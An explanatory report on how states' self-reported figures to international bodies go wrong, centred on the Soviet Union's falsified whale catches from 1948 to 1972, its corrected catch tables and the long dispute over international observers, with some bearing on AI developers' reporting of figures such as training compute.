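# False and flawed figures in states' reports to international bodies, and what they imply for AI reporting

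## How states report figures to international bodies, and how the figures go wrong

Governments that join an international agreement usually report on their own conduct under it. A whaling nation counts the whales its ships kill, a member of the European Union calculates its budget deficit, and a party to a climate treaty estimates its emissions. Each sends the result to an international body, which compares it with a quota, a limit or a promise. A self-report is a figure that a party compiles and submits about its own conduct.

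Some of the figures that states report about themselves have been badly wrong. Misreporting means submitting a figure that differs materially from the truth, whether deliberately or by mistake. Falsification is misreporting done knowingly. The best documented cases come from whaling, public finance and energy statistics. These cases are now relevant to artificial intelligence because governments have begun to ask AI developers for figures about themselves, such as the amount of computation used to train a model.

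### Why agreements rely on self-reports

International bodies rely on states' own figures mainly because nobody else has the records. *Many shades of wrong* (Aragão and Linsi, 2022), a study of how governments manipulate economic statistics, starts from the fact that only a national government holds the data behind them. To make its own estimate of a country's deficit, an outside body would need the government's permission to examine the same ledgers.

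Governments are slow to give that permission. *International Agreements Are Not Well Monitored* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed eight environmental agreements and found that the parties' own reports were the only formal source of information open to all members. GAO attributed this partly to governments' belief that stricter enforcement would leave the agreements with fewer members and weaker obligations. Commercial secrecy can also keep data from governments themselves. Companies that imported ozone-depleting chemicals often withheld the data from their own customs officials as confidential.

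Self-reports also cost international bodies less, because the reporting state pays for the counting. The secretariats (the permanent offices that administer each agreement) had between 4 and 20 staff in 1990, on budgets of less than $1 million to about $3 million a year. The International Labour Organization, which does examine what its members submit, used some 1,740 work-years of staff time annually and more than $165 million. Direct inspection can cost even more for each thing inspected. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) notes that thirty American inspectors lived beside a single Soviet missile factory for thirteen years.

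Few bodies outside the environmental field depend on self-reports alone. *Post-2012 Climate Policy* (2010), a survey by the American climate policy organisation C2ES, found that all the economic and human rights bodies it covered combined countries' reports with other inputs, such as expert reports. Unverified reports may still be useful. *The Proof Is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) cites research that associates reporting to human rights monitors with better human rights practice, though this association doesn't establish that reporting caused the better practice or that the reports were accurate.

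### From the local record to the secretariat

A national figure starts with a number that a ship's officer, a port clerk or a government accountant writes down. A regional office or ministry adds up the local numbers. A national authority designated by the government puts the total into the agreed format and sends it to the secretariat, which compiles a table for all the parties. The figure can change at each step.

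The first problem is that a state may never have recorded the data. Some parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had customs systems that did not distinguish one controlled chemical from another, so even an honest official could not have worked out the totals. The next problem is collecting the records. GAO heard of wildlife departments with a staff of one, and of rich countries that could not easily assemble records from many separate offices or gave the task a low priority.

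Near the top of the reporting chain, the people who compile the total must choose how to estimate missing figures, and politicians take an interest in the result. *Manipulating Statistics and Statisticians* (Billig and Marinho, 2025) places the first stage of political manipulation here, when a minister puts pressure on official statisticians. *Overview of corruption in the production of statistics* (Rahman, 2020) warns that breaches of integrity can occur at any stage from data collection to publication.

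Secretariats usually cannot correct the figures states send them, and most of those in GAO's review had no authority to verify them. The exception was the secretariat of CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species. It paid a private unit in Cambridge to analyse the parties' trade reports, published the violations, and in bad cases could recommend that parties stop trading with a country.

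Many reports did not arrive. For 1989, 25 of 104 parties to CITES reported by the deadline, and 13 of 57 parties to MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, sent their summaries of violations. Of the 65 parties to the Montreal Protocol, 52 reported, but only 29 of those reports were complete. The US State Department objected that a missing report does not prove a broken promise. GAO agreed, but said missing reports made compliance hard to judge either way. GAO's *International Environment* (1999) described much the same problem seven years later.

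### Pledge-and-review

Under pledge-and-review, each state sets its own commitment, reports on its progress, and has its report reviewed. The main example is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, which lets each state determine its own goals. According to ICLRC's *States’ Obligations in Relation to NDCs* (2026), a legal study of the national pledges, the draft text included a stronger option until the last days of negotiation. States would have jointly approved each country's goals under that option, which appeared alongside wording that left everything to the country itself.

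In expert review, outside specialists examine a party's report, working mostly from documents that the party supplies. The rules of the UNFCCC, the United Nations climate convention, set out how this works under the Paris Agreement. Every two years a party files a transparency report. The secretariat picks a team from a roster of experts nominated by governments and some intergovernmental organisations. The team sends questions, and the party should make every reasonable effort to provide the requested information within two weeks. After a week of review the team drafts its findings, the party comments, and the secretariat publishes the final version. Other governments may then put written questions to the party and raise more in an open session.

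Such a team can check whether the report follows the guidelines, whether a category of emissions is missing, and whether the stated method could have produced the stated total. Some reviews include a visit to the country, but only with its consent. The rules forbid the team to judge whether a pledge is ambitious enough or whether domestic policies are adequate, and they require the review to be "non-intrusive, non-punitive". A party may also mark information it shows the team as confidential, which keeps it from the public.

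Document review is poor at detecting false figures that are consistent with each other. If an official lowers a total and adjusts the supporting tables to match, the reviewer sees a report that follows the guidelines. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, told the European Ombudsman that before 2010 it depended on data from member states and had no audit powers. It put reservations on five of Greece's ten deficit notifications between 2005 and 2009 but could not prevent what it later described as deliberate misreporting. Reviewers may therefore suspect a figure for years without being able to replace it.

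Review improves honest reports, at least in the judgement of people who have worked on them. In *Challenges and Proposed Reforms to the UNFCCC Expert Review Process*, Hanle, Gillenwater and colleagues (2019) saw "material improvements" in reported information as a direct result of review. They relied on experience rather than measurement, and their institute trains reviewers, so it has an interest in the work. They were more concerned about staffing. They estimated that if every party filed its first Paris report on time, the system would need about three times as many experts as in 2017–2018, and 98 review officers where the secretariat had about 25.

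Money is still short. Under lead reviewers' draft conclusions, some work for 2026 and 2027 depends on supplementary resources (UNFCCC, 2026). The second round of reports is due in December 2026 (C2ES, *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review*, 2026). The agreement's compliance committee has also noted that a large number of parties had not communicated a pledge (UNFCCC, 2025).

### Five kinds of wrong figure

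A submitted figure can be wrong in at least five ways.

1. Invented: someone replaces the real count with a fictitious one, as Soviet officials did with whale catches between 1948 and 1972.
2. Reclassified under a convenient rule: the underlying records are real but an item goes into the wrong category or period, as when Greece, before 2004, recorded military spending in ways that broke European accounting rules.
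3. Omitted: a true item never enters the total, as with $1.37 billion of foreign debt that Mozambique concealed from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), an amount that Club of Mozambique puts at about 10.6 percent of the country's 2015 output.
4. Honestly undercounted: the compilers miss something without meaning to, as when Sri Lanka understated its government's unpaid bills because, Daily Mirror (2025) reported, individual ministries were late in declaring them.
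5. Correct only under an undisclosed method: the arithmetic is sound, but a reader who does not know the method will misread the result. Foreign investors' stakes in unlisted Danish companies come to anything from 22 to 156 percent of Denmark's annual output, depending on which of several accepted methods the statistician applies.

The Danish range comes from a study that Aragão and Linsi cite to show how much room international standards leave. Nobody accuses Denmark of abusing that room. In their own research on Greek deficits, Argentine inflation and Brazilian public finances, Aragão and Linsi found that governments rarely published a number their statisticians knew to be indefensible. More often, officials supplied a convenient guess where nobody knew the true value, or switched to a method that gave a more favourable figure. Sometimes they took indirect steps to improve the indicator,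 so that a correct calculation gave the figure they wanted. A reviewer who looks only for false numbers will miss this last practice, because the number is accurate. All three countries had elections, a press and some independent statisticians, so it would be rash to extend these findings to the Soviet Union.

Which remedy can work depends on the kind of error. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Inadequate statistics and faulty analysis*, accuracy depends on both a country's ability to compile data and its willingness to supply them. A penalty affects only willingness. It discourages lying, but a wildlife department with one employee would still be understaffed, and the threat of a penalty may lead it to send a guess, or nothing.

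The IMF, which lends to governments and monitors their economies, makes this distinction in its rules. Under its *Review of Data Provision to the Fund for Surveillance Purposes* (2024), supplying inaccurate data counts as failing to supply data, but a member that could not have done better has broken no obligation, and the Fund gives it the benefit of any doubt. Such a member can expect the Fund to ask it to strengthen its statistics, and it may ask for technical help. A member that could have done better faces a deadline to fix the problem, then public censure, then loss of access to the Fund's general lending. If the member persists for six more months, the Fund may suspend its voting rights, and after another six months the Fund may begin to expel it.

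Sri Lanka's case does not fit neatly into either of these two tracks. The IMF accepted that the error was inadvertent but still found a breach, presumably because a government that fails to collect its ministries' bills on time is not strictly unable to do so. An honest error can therefore still be a breach if better administration would have prevented it.

Before the present framework took shape in 2004, IMF staff observed that the Fund's sanctions were so severe that it was reluctant to use them. The IMF's *Carrots and Sticks*, a chapter of the Fund's official history, records that false information from borrowers, whether deliberate or negligent, became a serious issue only in the 1990s, and that the Fund had to devise its policies as it went. The Fund still relies primarily on cooperation to obtain data, according to staff guidance in its *Data Provision to the Fund for Surveillance Purposes*.

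### What can contradict a report

Outsiders checking a state's figures need evidence that the state did not shape. Insiders are the most direct source. A ship's biologist or a government statistician may have kept the original numbers, and can say who changed them and on whose orders. But speaking out is risky, and insiders may wait until the government they served is gone.

Rival records come from another party to the same transaction. When one country exports a protected animal skin and another imports it, each has a certificate, and the two should agree. A balance check compares figures within one country, where the amount supplied must equal the amount used plus what is left. If mines and importers supplied more coal than power stations and factories reported burning, and stockpiles have not grown, one of the figures is wrong. A discrepancy of this sort lay behind China's coal revision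 of 2015.

Statistical checks need only the submitted numbers. Under Benford's law, low first digits are more common than high ones in many naturally occurring sets of figures, and people who make up numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern. Another warning sign is an unnatural cluster of values just on the favourable side of a limit. Aragão and Linsi describe studies that found departures from Benford's law in the external accounts of countries in economic distress, and income figures that clustered around the World Bank's thresholds for aid. Both patterns are grounds for suspicion, but neither shows what the true value is.

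Physical measurements, such as air samples and photographs of the ground, don't rely on paperwork. They have their own uncertainties because they seldom measure the reported quantity directly. In the studies that Aragão and Linsi review, electricity data suggest that Chinese provinces overstated their economic growth, while satellite images of lights at night suggest that the national figures may have understated growth.

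Inspection puts people or cameras on the site. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 33 arms control treaties and found that states nearly always inspected each other under two-state agreements, while almost half of the agreements among many states used an institution's inspectors. An inspector can compare a declaration with what it describes, provided the state has declared the right place or must admit inspectors to places it hasn't declared.

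Apart from insiders, these sources mostly establish that a figure is wrong, without showing whether anyone knew. For each case, one therefore has to ask who gained from the error, who was supposed to check the figure, how long the error lasted, what exposed it, and what consequences the reporting party faced. The known cases are a skewed sample because they exclude falsifications that nobody has exposed, so their frequency is a poor guide to how common the practice is.

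## Soviet whaling, 1948–1972: how catches were falsified

The Soviet Union was one of fifteen governments that signed the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) in Washington. The convention set up the International Whaling Commission, in which each member had one vote. The Commission could amend the convention's Schedule, which contained the detailed rules.

In the Antarctic, the Schedule limited each season's catch of baleen whales (those that filter their food from the water) to 16,000 "blue-whale units". A unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, on the assumption that these gave about the same amount of oil. The Schedule banned killing right whales and gray whales, except by indigenous people hunting for their own food. It also protected calves and the females with them. For other large species it set minimum lengths,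 such as 70 feet for a blue whale and 35 feet for a sperm whale. Crews had to measure every whale on deck with a steel tape. Other rules closed parts of the ocean and allowed Antarctic baleen whaling only between 15 December and 1 April.

Governments had to send their catch figures to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics in Sandefjord, Norway. Antarctic totals were due every week because the Commission, or a body acting for it, used them to set a closing date for the season once the fleets' combined catch neared the limit.

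Whalers hunted from small catcher boats, which delivered the carcasses to a factory ship for cutting up and boiling. Each factory ship had to carry at least two inspectors. The government whose flag the ship flew chose and paid these inspectors, punished any offences they found, and reported the details to the Commission. The convention gave neither the Bureau nor the Commission inspectors of its own. The International Whaling Commission's *Schedule to the International Whaling Convention, 1946* (1961) shows that governments still chose and paid the inspectors.

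### The plan, the bonus and the ratchet

Soviet whaling was a state industry, and the State Planning Committee set its production targets for every month, year and five-year period. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) reconstructs the pay rules from formerly secret reports and interviews with retired whalers and biologists. Workers who met the target received a bonus of 25 percent of their salary, which rose to 60 percent if they beat the target by 20 percent. Fleets calculated the bonus monthly, so a large catch in January did not raise February's bonus, and crews had no reason to slow down. Captains who missed the target risked demotion, and poorly rated workers could expect no job the next season. Many people were waiting to replace them because whaling paid some of the highest wages in Soviet industry.

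Planners often set the next year's target at the level the fleet had just reached, a rule known as a ratchet. The fleet of the factory ship *Sovetskaya Rossiya* had a target of 128,500 tons for the 1961–62 season and produced about 141,900. Its next target was 138,150 tons, and it produced about 154,000. Alfred Berzin, a biologist who sailed with the fleets, described the formula in his memoir, *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* (2008), as the previous year's production plus some increase. Ivashchenko and colleagues found it less regular, and in some years saw no connection between the target and the last result. Even without an increase, a successful crew had to repeat its best catch to keep the 25 percent, and had to do so from whale populations it had just reduced.

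The larger bonus seems to have been rare. In the reports that Ivashchenko and colleagues examined, mostly from the North Pacific, only the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet beat a yearly target by a fifth, reaching 121 percent in 1967. That September it found a group of right whales off the island of Sakhalin and killed all 126 in about a week. The fleet beat its target for the month by 69 percent. Forbidden whales therefore counted towards the bonus, although the convention prohibited paying catcher-boat crews bonuses for them.

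Planners measured success by gross output, the total weight of the whales caught. Nobody could weigh a whale at sea, so crews measured its length and looked up the weight in a standard table. A carcass counted in full even if it was rotten and the crew threw it straight back overboard. The recorded length determined both whether the whale was legal and how much it counted toward the plan, which later caused trouble for the people falsifying the records.

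By the mid-1960s some fleets could not reach their targets even by breaking the rules. The inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok* reported that the fleet killed 6,006 whales in 1966, 4,391 of them (73 percent) in violation of whaling regulations, and still missed its target. They blamed bad weather, a sharp fall in the number of whales and a shortage of baleen whales south of the Aleutian Islands. In the same report, they admitted that they had allowed every violation in order to meet the plan (Ivashchenko and Clapham, *Too Much Is Never Enough*, 2014).

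Officials in Moscow sometimes wanted the rules followed. In 1968 the inspectors on the *Dalniy Vostok* forbade the killing of undersized sperm whales, until a senior fisheries official suggested by telegram that they help the captains to fulfil the plan unconditionally. In late May the fleet began what the inspectors called "large-scale extermination of undersized whales". Later in the season two telegrams arrived together. In one, the first vice-minister of fisheries called illegal catches unacceptable. The other contained a suggestion to add 12,000 tons to the plan. The inspectors issued such strict warnings that catches dropped sharply, and for three days the fleet caught nothing. The killing then resumed, because the fleet could not meet the target without it. Ivashchenko and Clapham could not establish why certain officials objected, but in every case they found, production took precedence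 over the rules.

### From the deck to the Bureau

Soviet whaling fleets recorded their catches accurately before the figures were falsified. When a catcher boat killed a whale, its crew wrote the date, position, species and harpooner's name on the front of a form called a whale passport. On the factory ship, scientists filled in the back with the whale's length, sex and blubber thickness, and noted whether a female was pregnant or producing milk. A seaman also entered the main details in a journal. The state classified all these papers as secret, so crews could record a protected species without fear that a foreigner would see the entry. Scientists used the passports for their annual reports, after which the rules required the passports to be destroyed, usually by burning.

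According to Ivashchenko and colleagues, the national inspector and the Engineer of Whaling "cleaned" the data for outside use every day or every week. The engineer was an officer who plotted the catches on a map and organised the collection of carcasses. The two men deleted records of protected whales or changed them to fin, sei or minke whales, which were usually legal to catch. They also removed records of calves, nursing females and whales killed in a closed area or out of season.

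The two men deleted whales that were far below the minimum length. If a whale was only a little too short, someone added half a metre or a metre to its length, occasionally while the crew was still cutting it up. The standard table gave longer whales a higher weight, so these additions upset the production figures. To compensate, the men sometimes recorded a large whale as shorter than it was, without changing its other measurements. The altered data therefore had too few whales below the minimum length and suspiciously many just above it, a pattern that statistical tests can detect.

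At the end of the season the inspector and the engineer edited the whole record again, sometimes with help from the fleet's scientists. They left in a few infractions, because a record with none would have looked implausible. The Ministry of Fisheries in Moscow then combined the figures from all the fleets and shore stations. One former inspector remembered fleets sending false data directly to the Bureau, but others disagreed, and Ivashchenko and colleagues side with the others. Each fleet's figures might look harmless, but only an office that saw all of them could keep the national total within the quota.

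Some fleets also falsified the secret reports that they sent to their own government. *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* (2013) compares different reports on the *Dalniy Vostok*'s 1967 season. The scientists and inspectors recorded 5,097 whales, including 132 right whales, 124 gray whales and 43 blue whales. The production report listed 4,785 whales and none of those three species, but it included 267 humpbacks where the scientists had counted 36. Part of the surplus may be right whales, because the fleet's inspectors described that year how managers recorded one right whale as two humpbacks. Humpbacks were also protected in the North Pacific by then, so this swap would not have made the catch legal.

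It is unclear why anyone would hide catches of protected species in a document that foreigners would never read. For sperm whales, the researchers suggest that whoever wrote the production reports may have wanted to preserve the average weights that planners had used to calculate the target. The researchers found no explanation for the missing blue whales. Where the reports conflict, they rely on the scientists' and inspectors' figures, as people who had worked in the fleets advised.

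### Inspectors who shared the bonus

The inspectors on whom the convention relied to report illegal catches helped remove them from the record. The convention allowed a government to employ its inspectors through a ministry with no stake in whaling, but the Soviet inspectors worked for the ministry that ran the fleets. They also received every type of production bonus, whereas the scientists on board did not. A strict inspector would have cut his own pay and that of the crew, with whom he shared a ship for seven or eight months.

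The inspectors' instructions also conflicted. In their report on the 1967 season, the *Dalniy Vostok*'s inspectors described their main task as helping to fulfil the plan and reducing violations. They added that the fleet would have missed its yearly target if it had strictly followed the regulations.

Some inspectors tried to enforce the rules. In September 1968 an inspector with the *Vladivostok* fleet found it hunting bowhead whales, a protected species, and cabled Moscow. The captain carried on for two weeks before the ministry ordered him to stop. The same inspector's report lists 869 illegally killed whales but only 91 fines, totalling 1,540 roubles and imposed on 21 people. Each person was fined about 73 roubles on average, roughly a week's pay at the average salary in one fleet a few years earlier. Captains and harpooners earned much more than average, so a fine would have cost them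 far less than a lost bonus. Killing a protected species rarely led to punishment. In the *Dalniy Vostok*'s 1967 season the inspectors issued a fine for only one of the 132 right whales killed.

The presence of outsiders on board may have deterred illegal catches at first. Norwegians sailed on the *Slava*, the first Soviet factory ship in the Antarctic, during its first two seasons, and Ivashchenko and colleagues say this is why illegal catches there began only in the 1948–49 season. International observers did not join the fleets until 1972.

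### Why some species were over-reported

Although the Soviet Union was trying to hide its catches, its officials reported more fin whales than their fleets had killed. They reported 52,931 in the Antarctic, where the true figure was 44,960, and in the North Pacific they overstated their catches of both fin and sei whales.

Ivashchenko and colleagues explain the surplus of reported fin whales as a way to account for the products of unreported catches. Humpbacks left out of the catch record still yielded oil and meat, and a reader who compared the declared whales with the declared oil might have noticed that there was too much oil for so few whales. Adding fin whales, which were legal to catch for most of the period, made the declared catch consistent with the declared oil.

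The historian Kurkpatrick Dorsey has proposed a different motive, which is that the Soviets added whales to their weekly returns to make the Antarctic limit seem closer. The Bureau would then end the season early, and the Soviet fleets could go on hunting without competitors or witnesses. Ivashchenko and Clapham made only a quick check of this idea, and thought the over-reporting was too small to have worked. The totals are also evidence against it. At the Schedule's rates, the extra fin whales reported in the Antarctic equalled about 4,000 blue-whale units over the whole period, while the blue, humpback and sei whales left out of the reports equalled about 32,000. Overall, the false reports made the catch look smaller and would have tended to prolong the season. The Soviets could still have used the tactic in a particular year, and Ivashchenko and Clapham say the reasons for over-reporting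 are still not entirely clear.

### How many whales were missing

The falsification grew as the Soviet Union sent more fleets to the Antarctic. Until 1959 the *Slava* was the only Soviet factory ship there, but by the 1961–62 season there were four. That season the Soviet Union reported taking 18.5 percent of the whales killed in the Antarctic, but its real share was 28 percent. In 1966–67 the *Sovetskaya Rossiya*'s fleet took about 1,018 blue-whale units, nearly the whole quota of 1,067 for all three Soviet fleets in the Antarctic.

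The table gives the corrected figures that Ivashchenko and Clapham published for the Antarctic (1946–1986) and the North Pacific (1948–1979).

| Region and species | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic: humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Antarctic: sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Antarctic: minke | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Antarctic: sei | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Antarctic: blue and pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
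| Antarctic: southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Antarctic: fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| **Antarctic: all species** | **185,768** | **338,336** |
| North Pacific: sperm | 132,505 | 157,680 |
| North Pacific: sei | 11,363 | 7,698 |
| North Pacific: right | 11 | 681 |
| **North Pacific: all species** | **169,615** | **194,177** |

Worldwide, the Soviet Union killed roughly 178,000 more whales than it reported. Ivashchenko and Clapham give the difference as 178,726 in their abstract and 177,130 in their text, and do not explain the discrepancy. Some uncertainty is unavoidable because true records are missing for several North Pacific seasons. For those seasons, they estimated the sperm whale catch from the gap between true and reported figures in better documented seasons.

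The net figure also understates the falsification, because the fin and sei whales that officials invented offset some of the real whales they left out. If we count only the species that officials under-reported in each ocean, about 190,000 whales are missing. The entries that reached the Bureau's tables were often wrong too. In their North Pacific study, Ivashchenko and colleagues warn against treating the reported 89 percent of that catch as accurate, because many entries gave a false species, sex or length.

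### Damage to the stocks and to the Commission's decisions

Humpbacks in the waters south of Australia and New Zealand collapsed most sharply. In 1949 the Commission limited the Antarctic catch to 1,250 humpbacks a season, and it later tightened the rules until the species had full protection in the Southern Hemisphere in 1963. Two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 in two seasons, from 1959 to 1961. Shore stations in Australia and New Zealand ran out of whales and closed. Half a century later, the humpbacks of Oceania were still recovering more slowly than scientists expected.

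Nineteenth-century whalers had already made right whales scarce in the North Pacific before the Soviet fleets arrived. The 681 that Soviet crews killed there probably included most of those left in the eastern half of that ocean. A later estimate put the eastern population at about 30.

It is harder to say how much of this accurate Soviet figures would have prevented. The false reports mainly concealed the killing that did the damage. The Commission was also slow to act on the warnings it did receive. In 1954 its scientific advisers recommended cutting the Antarctic limit from 15,500 units to 14,500, but the members could not agree even on a cut of 500. Other countries' legal catches were depleting the same populations, and Japan falsified some of its whaling data too. Accurate Soviet figures would have given the advisers a stronger case, but the whaling nations had a record of outvoting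 them.

In one case, though, false data seem to have turned a protective rule into a harmful one. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported most of them as males of legal size. Members of the Commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males. They lowered the minimum length from 11.6 metres to 9.2 to shift hunting towards females, which are smaller. But whalers had already severely depleted the females, as Ivashchenko and Clapham note, citing Berzin's memoir. In the mid-1960s the Commission had recorded that the 11.6-metre limit should protect most females if whalers obeyed it.

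The accounts differ on the earlier limit. The North Pacific study by Ivashchenko and colleagues dates the change to 1972 and describes it as a reduction from 35 feet (10.7 metres) to 30. It also gives the earlier limit as 35 feet for land stations and 38 feet (11.6 metres) for factory ships, which may explain the difference. Both accounts give about the same new limit, which allowed whalers to take females that the old one had protected.

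The false catch figures kept distorting scientific work after the whaling stopped. The Commission's scientists judge how far a population has fallen by comparing its present size with its size before whaling, which they estimate partly from catch records. If thousands of kills are missing from those records, the scientists will underestimate both the original population and its decline.

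## Soviet whaling, 1955–2014: observers, suspicion and disclosure

Other whaling nations suspected the Soviet Union of cheating long before anyone could prove it. Dorsey found frequent talk of it in the early 1950s, mainly because whalers had seen Soviet crews killing whales out of season. H. K. Salvesen, a prominent British whaler, tried to organise a boycott of the Commission's meeting in Moscow, but the others would not join him. The Soviet Union was concealing relatively few kills then, so the suspicion may partly have reflected general distrust of the country.

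In 1960 whaling companies and officials met in Norway to discuss terms for rejoining the convention. Soviet delegates had been voting against longer seasons and against suspending the catch limit. Some of those present thought this was because the Russians did not follow the rules themselves and saw them only as a restraint on their competitors.

Nobody made this charge at the Commission. The Norwegians feared that the Soviet Union would withdraw, making agreement on catches impossible. The convention also gave them no procedure for making the charge. A government could report its own ships' infractions but not another country's, and the whaling nations resisted changing this. Holt, a fisheries scientist who advised the Commission, remembered many complaints in the corridors about Soviet factory ships in the wrong waters or at the wrong time of year. Few reached the published reports. Soviet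 officials said their fleets stopped in the tropics to train harpooners.

Some outsiders trusted the Soviet Union to look after its own interests. The Japanese scientist Masaharu Nishiwaki wrote in 1959 that it would not deplete the whales its industry depended on. He did not take into account the state production plan and the bonuses tied to it.

### Clues in the data

In 1960 the Commission asked three outside scientists, including Sidney Holt, to assess the Antarctic whale populations. In most countries' records, both the catch for a given amount of hunting and the average length of the whales fell year after year. The Soviet figures showed no such trend and were, in Holt's words, "all over the place". Alexei Solyanik, who commanded the *Slava* fleet, advised him that the committee should not waste too much time on them. The three scientists left out most of the Soviet data and analysed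 the rest, so they could finish the assessment without anyone having to explain what was wrong with the Soviet figures.

Holt's recollections are somewhat inconsistent. In Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century*, he says that in the 1960s it never occurred to the committee that the Soviet Union was falsifying its statistics. Perhaps people who readily believed that Soviet captains poached whales did not imagine that a ministry was rewriting the returns of whole fleets.

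The size of the Soviet fleet was another clue. From 1959 to 1962 the Soviet Union agreed to limit itself to 3,000 blue-whale units a season, which two fleets could easily have caught, yet it expanded from two fleets to four. Other governments may have assumed that a planned economy did not need its ships to make a profit. That explanation became harder to believe when the Commission, acting on the three scientists' work, cut the total limit to 4,500 units, because the Soviet share was a fifth, or 900 units for four large fleets. Soviet delegates, who had earlier supported lower limits, began to oppose almost every reduction.

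The best evidence came from humpback whales. In 1963, after the Australian and New Zealand shore stations had run out of whales, the Commission "took note" of a sharp rise in deaths among the humpbacks that fed south of Australia. According to Clapham and Ivashchenko in *A Whale of a Deception*, Graeme Chittleborough, an Australian biologist who had worked with his country's whaling industry, estimated from his own data how fast the humpbacks were dying and found that the known catches could not account for it. He concluded in a 1965 paper that someone was killing large numbers illegally.

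He also had evidence from two whale tags. Scientists tracked whales by firing numbered steel cylinders, called Discovery tags, into them and waiting for whalers to find the tags during butchering. In 1962 the Soviet Union reported finding tag 15898 in a sperm whale and tag 21815 in a fin whale. The Commission's own list of tags showed that both had been fired into humpbacks, so someone had changed the species in the Soviet records.

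Some people blamed copying errors for the mismatch. That was a reasonable explanation for two tags on their own, but less reasonable given the missing humpbacks. Chittleborough cited the tags as evidence but did not name the country responsible, and nobody at the Commission followed up his paper.

### Complaints inside the Soviet Union

Soviet biologists saw the falsification firsthand. Yuri Mikhalev joined the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* in 1964, and the first whale he saw was a Bryde's whale, a warm-water species, which the fleet had killed in the Gulf of Aden. His superior logged it as a sei whale on the orders of the KGB officer on board, because Bryde's whales do not live in the Antarctic and the fleet was not supposed to hunt anywhere else.

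Mikhalev and several colleagues complained, and the authorities stopped his pay for eight months. When he kept writing to the Ministry of Fisheries, the minister, Alexander Ishkov, summoned the group to Moscow. Ishkov offered to end the whaling the next day if they could tell him what would replace its products in the Five-Year Plan. Mikhalev warned that there would be no whales left for their grandchildren. "Your grandchildren aren't the ones who can remove me from my job," Ishkov replied. Some years later a vice-minister set up a commission to investigate. Mikhalev gave the commission proof of the falsification, but it blamed nobody in its report.

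Taking the evidence abroad would have been dangerous. Robert Brownell, an American whale biologist, told Science (2009) that the biologists had to sign a statement for the KGB promising never to release their data. The fleets seldom called at foreign ports, and when they did, crew members went ashore only in small, escorted groups.

### The long argument over observers

In 1954 or 1955 (accounts differ), Norway proposed that whaling fleets carry observers from other countries. The proposal became the International Observer Scheme. It would have placed foreign observers on Soviet ships, where Soviet inspectors were helping to hide the illegal catch.

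In a secret report on the 1961–62 season, Soviet scientists on the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* repeated an estimate from an industry meeting in Moscow that "60% of whales killed by the Soviet whaling fleets in the Antarctic represented violations". They wrote that with observers on board, the fleets could no longer take any of these whales. Humpbacks, about two-fifths of their own fleet's catch that season, would disappear from it completely.

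The Commission's procedures kept the proposal off its formal agenda until 1957. Norway and the Netherlands then temporarily left the convention in a dispute over how to divide the Antarctic catch. The Soviet Union declined to discuss observers in their absence, arguing that a scheme would be useless while any country whaling in the Antarctic remained outside. The objection was reasonable, but Soviet officials raised others once it no longer applied. They next wanted to wait until the five whaling nations had ratified their 1962 agreement on national shares, which took another year. Ishkov, then both Soviet commissioner and fisheries minister, had already insisted that any observers on Soviet ships come from communist countries.

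The members agreed on draft rules in 1963. The Soviet Union then refused to apply them unless the others first revised its 20 percent share of the catch. Japan would not discuss shares until everyone had accepted the rules and a catch limit for the 1964–65 season. In 1965 the Soviet delegation said it favoured observers, provided that the scheme and the quota also covered shore stations and that the others settled the question of shares. The draft agreement expired after the 1965–66 season without coming into operation.

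In 1966 the Soviet Union obtained a larger share, 30.5 percent, but the delay continued. The members had to draw up a new scheme and disagreed over whether ships and shore stations should come under the same rules, as the Soviet Union wanted. The scheme also required a change to the Schedule, so it had to go through the Commission's slow amendment procedure. The Commission accepted it in 1971, and observers joined the fleets in 1972.

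The Soviet Union may not have made these demands only to gain time. A bigger legal share was also useful, if only because it made the size of the fleet easier to explain. But time probably mattered more, since its fleets were exceeding their quota anyway. Between 1968 and 1972, three Soviet fleets with a combined Antarctic quota of less than 1,000 units took between 2,100 and 2,700 units every season, besides thousands of sperm whales.

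Japan often helped the Soviet Union put off a decision on observers, possibly because Norwegian whalers suspected Japanese crews of taking undersized whales. By the time observers finally sailed, the damage to whale populations was already severe, according to *Illegal Whaling for Humpbacks by the Soviet Union in the Antarctic, 1947-1972*.

### Observers from a trading partner

The scheme did make cheating harder. The mass killing of protected species ended at about the time the scheme began. The lengths Japan reported for female sperm whales also changed abruptly, which suggests that its crews had been falsifying them and now found this harder.

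Some falsification continued, however. Under the scheme, countries agreed to exchange observers, so Japanese observers sailed with Soviet fleets and Soviet observers with Japanese ones. Brownell, Ivashchenko and colleagues identified this as a major failing in *Implications of SC/61/IA 20*, a 2009 note to the Commission's Scientific Committee. Both countries had an interest in the whaling they were supposed to watch, and the Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan at sea. A Japanese observer who reported a Soviet offence would have made trouble for his own country's supplier, and could expect Soviet observers to look harder at Japanese ships.

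Even an honest observer was easy to evade. He had to monitor a ship that worked around the clock, and the catcher boats radioed ahead when they were bringing in a forbidden whale. Yulia Ivashchenko, a Russian biologist who has studied the records, explained in Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* that the crew then had to keep him off the deck for about half an hour while they cut up the carcass. In 1972 a crewman in the North Pacific did this by throwing a party for his absent wife's birthday, with plenty of vodka, while his shipmates butchered a blue whale. Soviet whalers killed at least 17 blue whales in the first year of the observer scheme.

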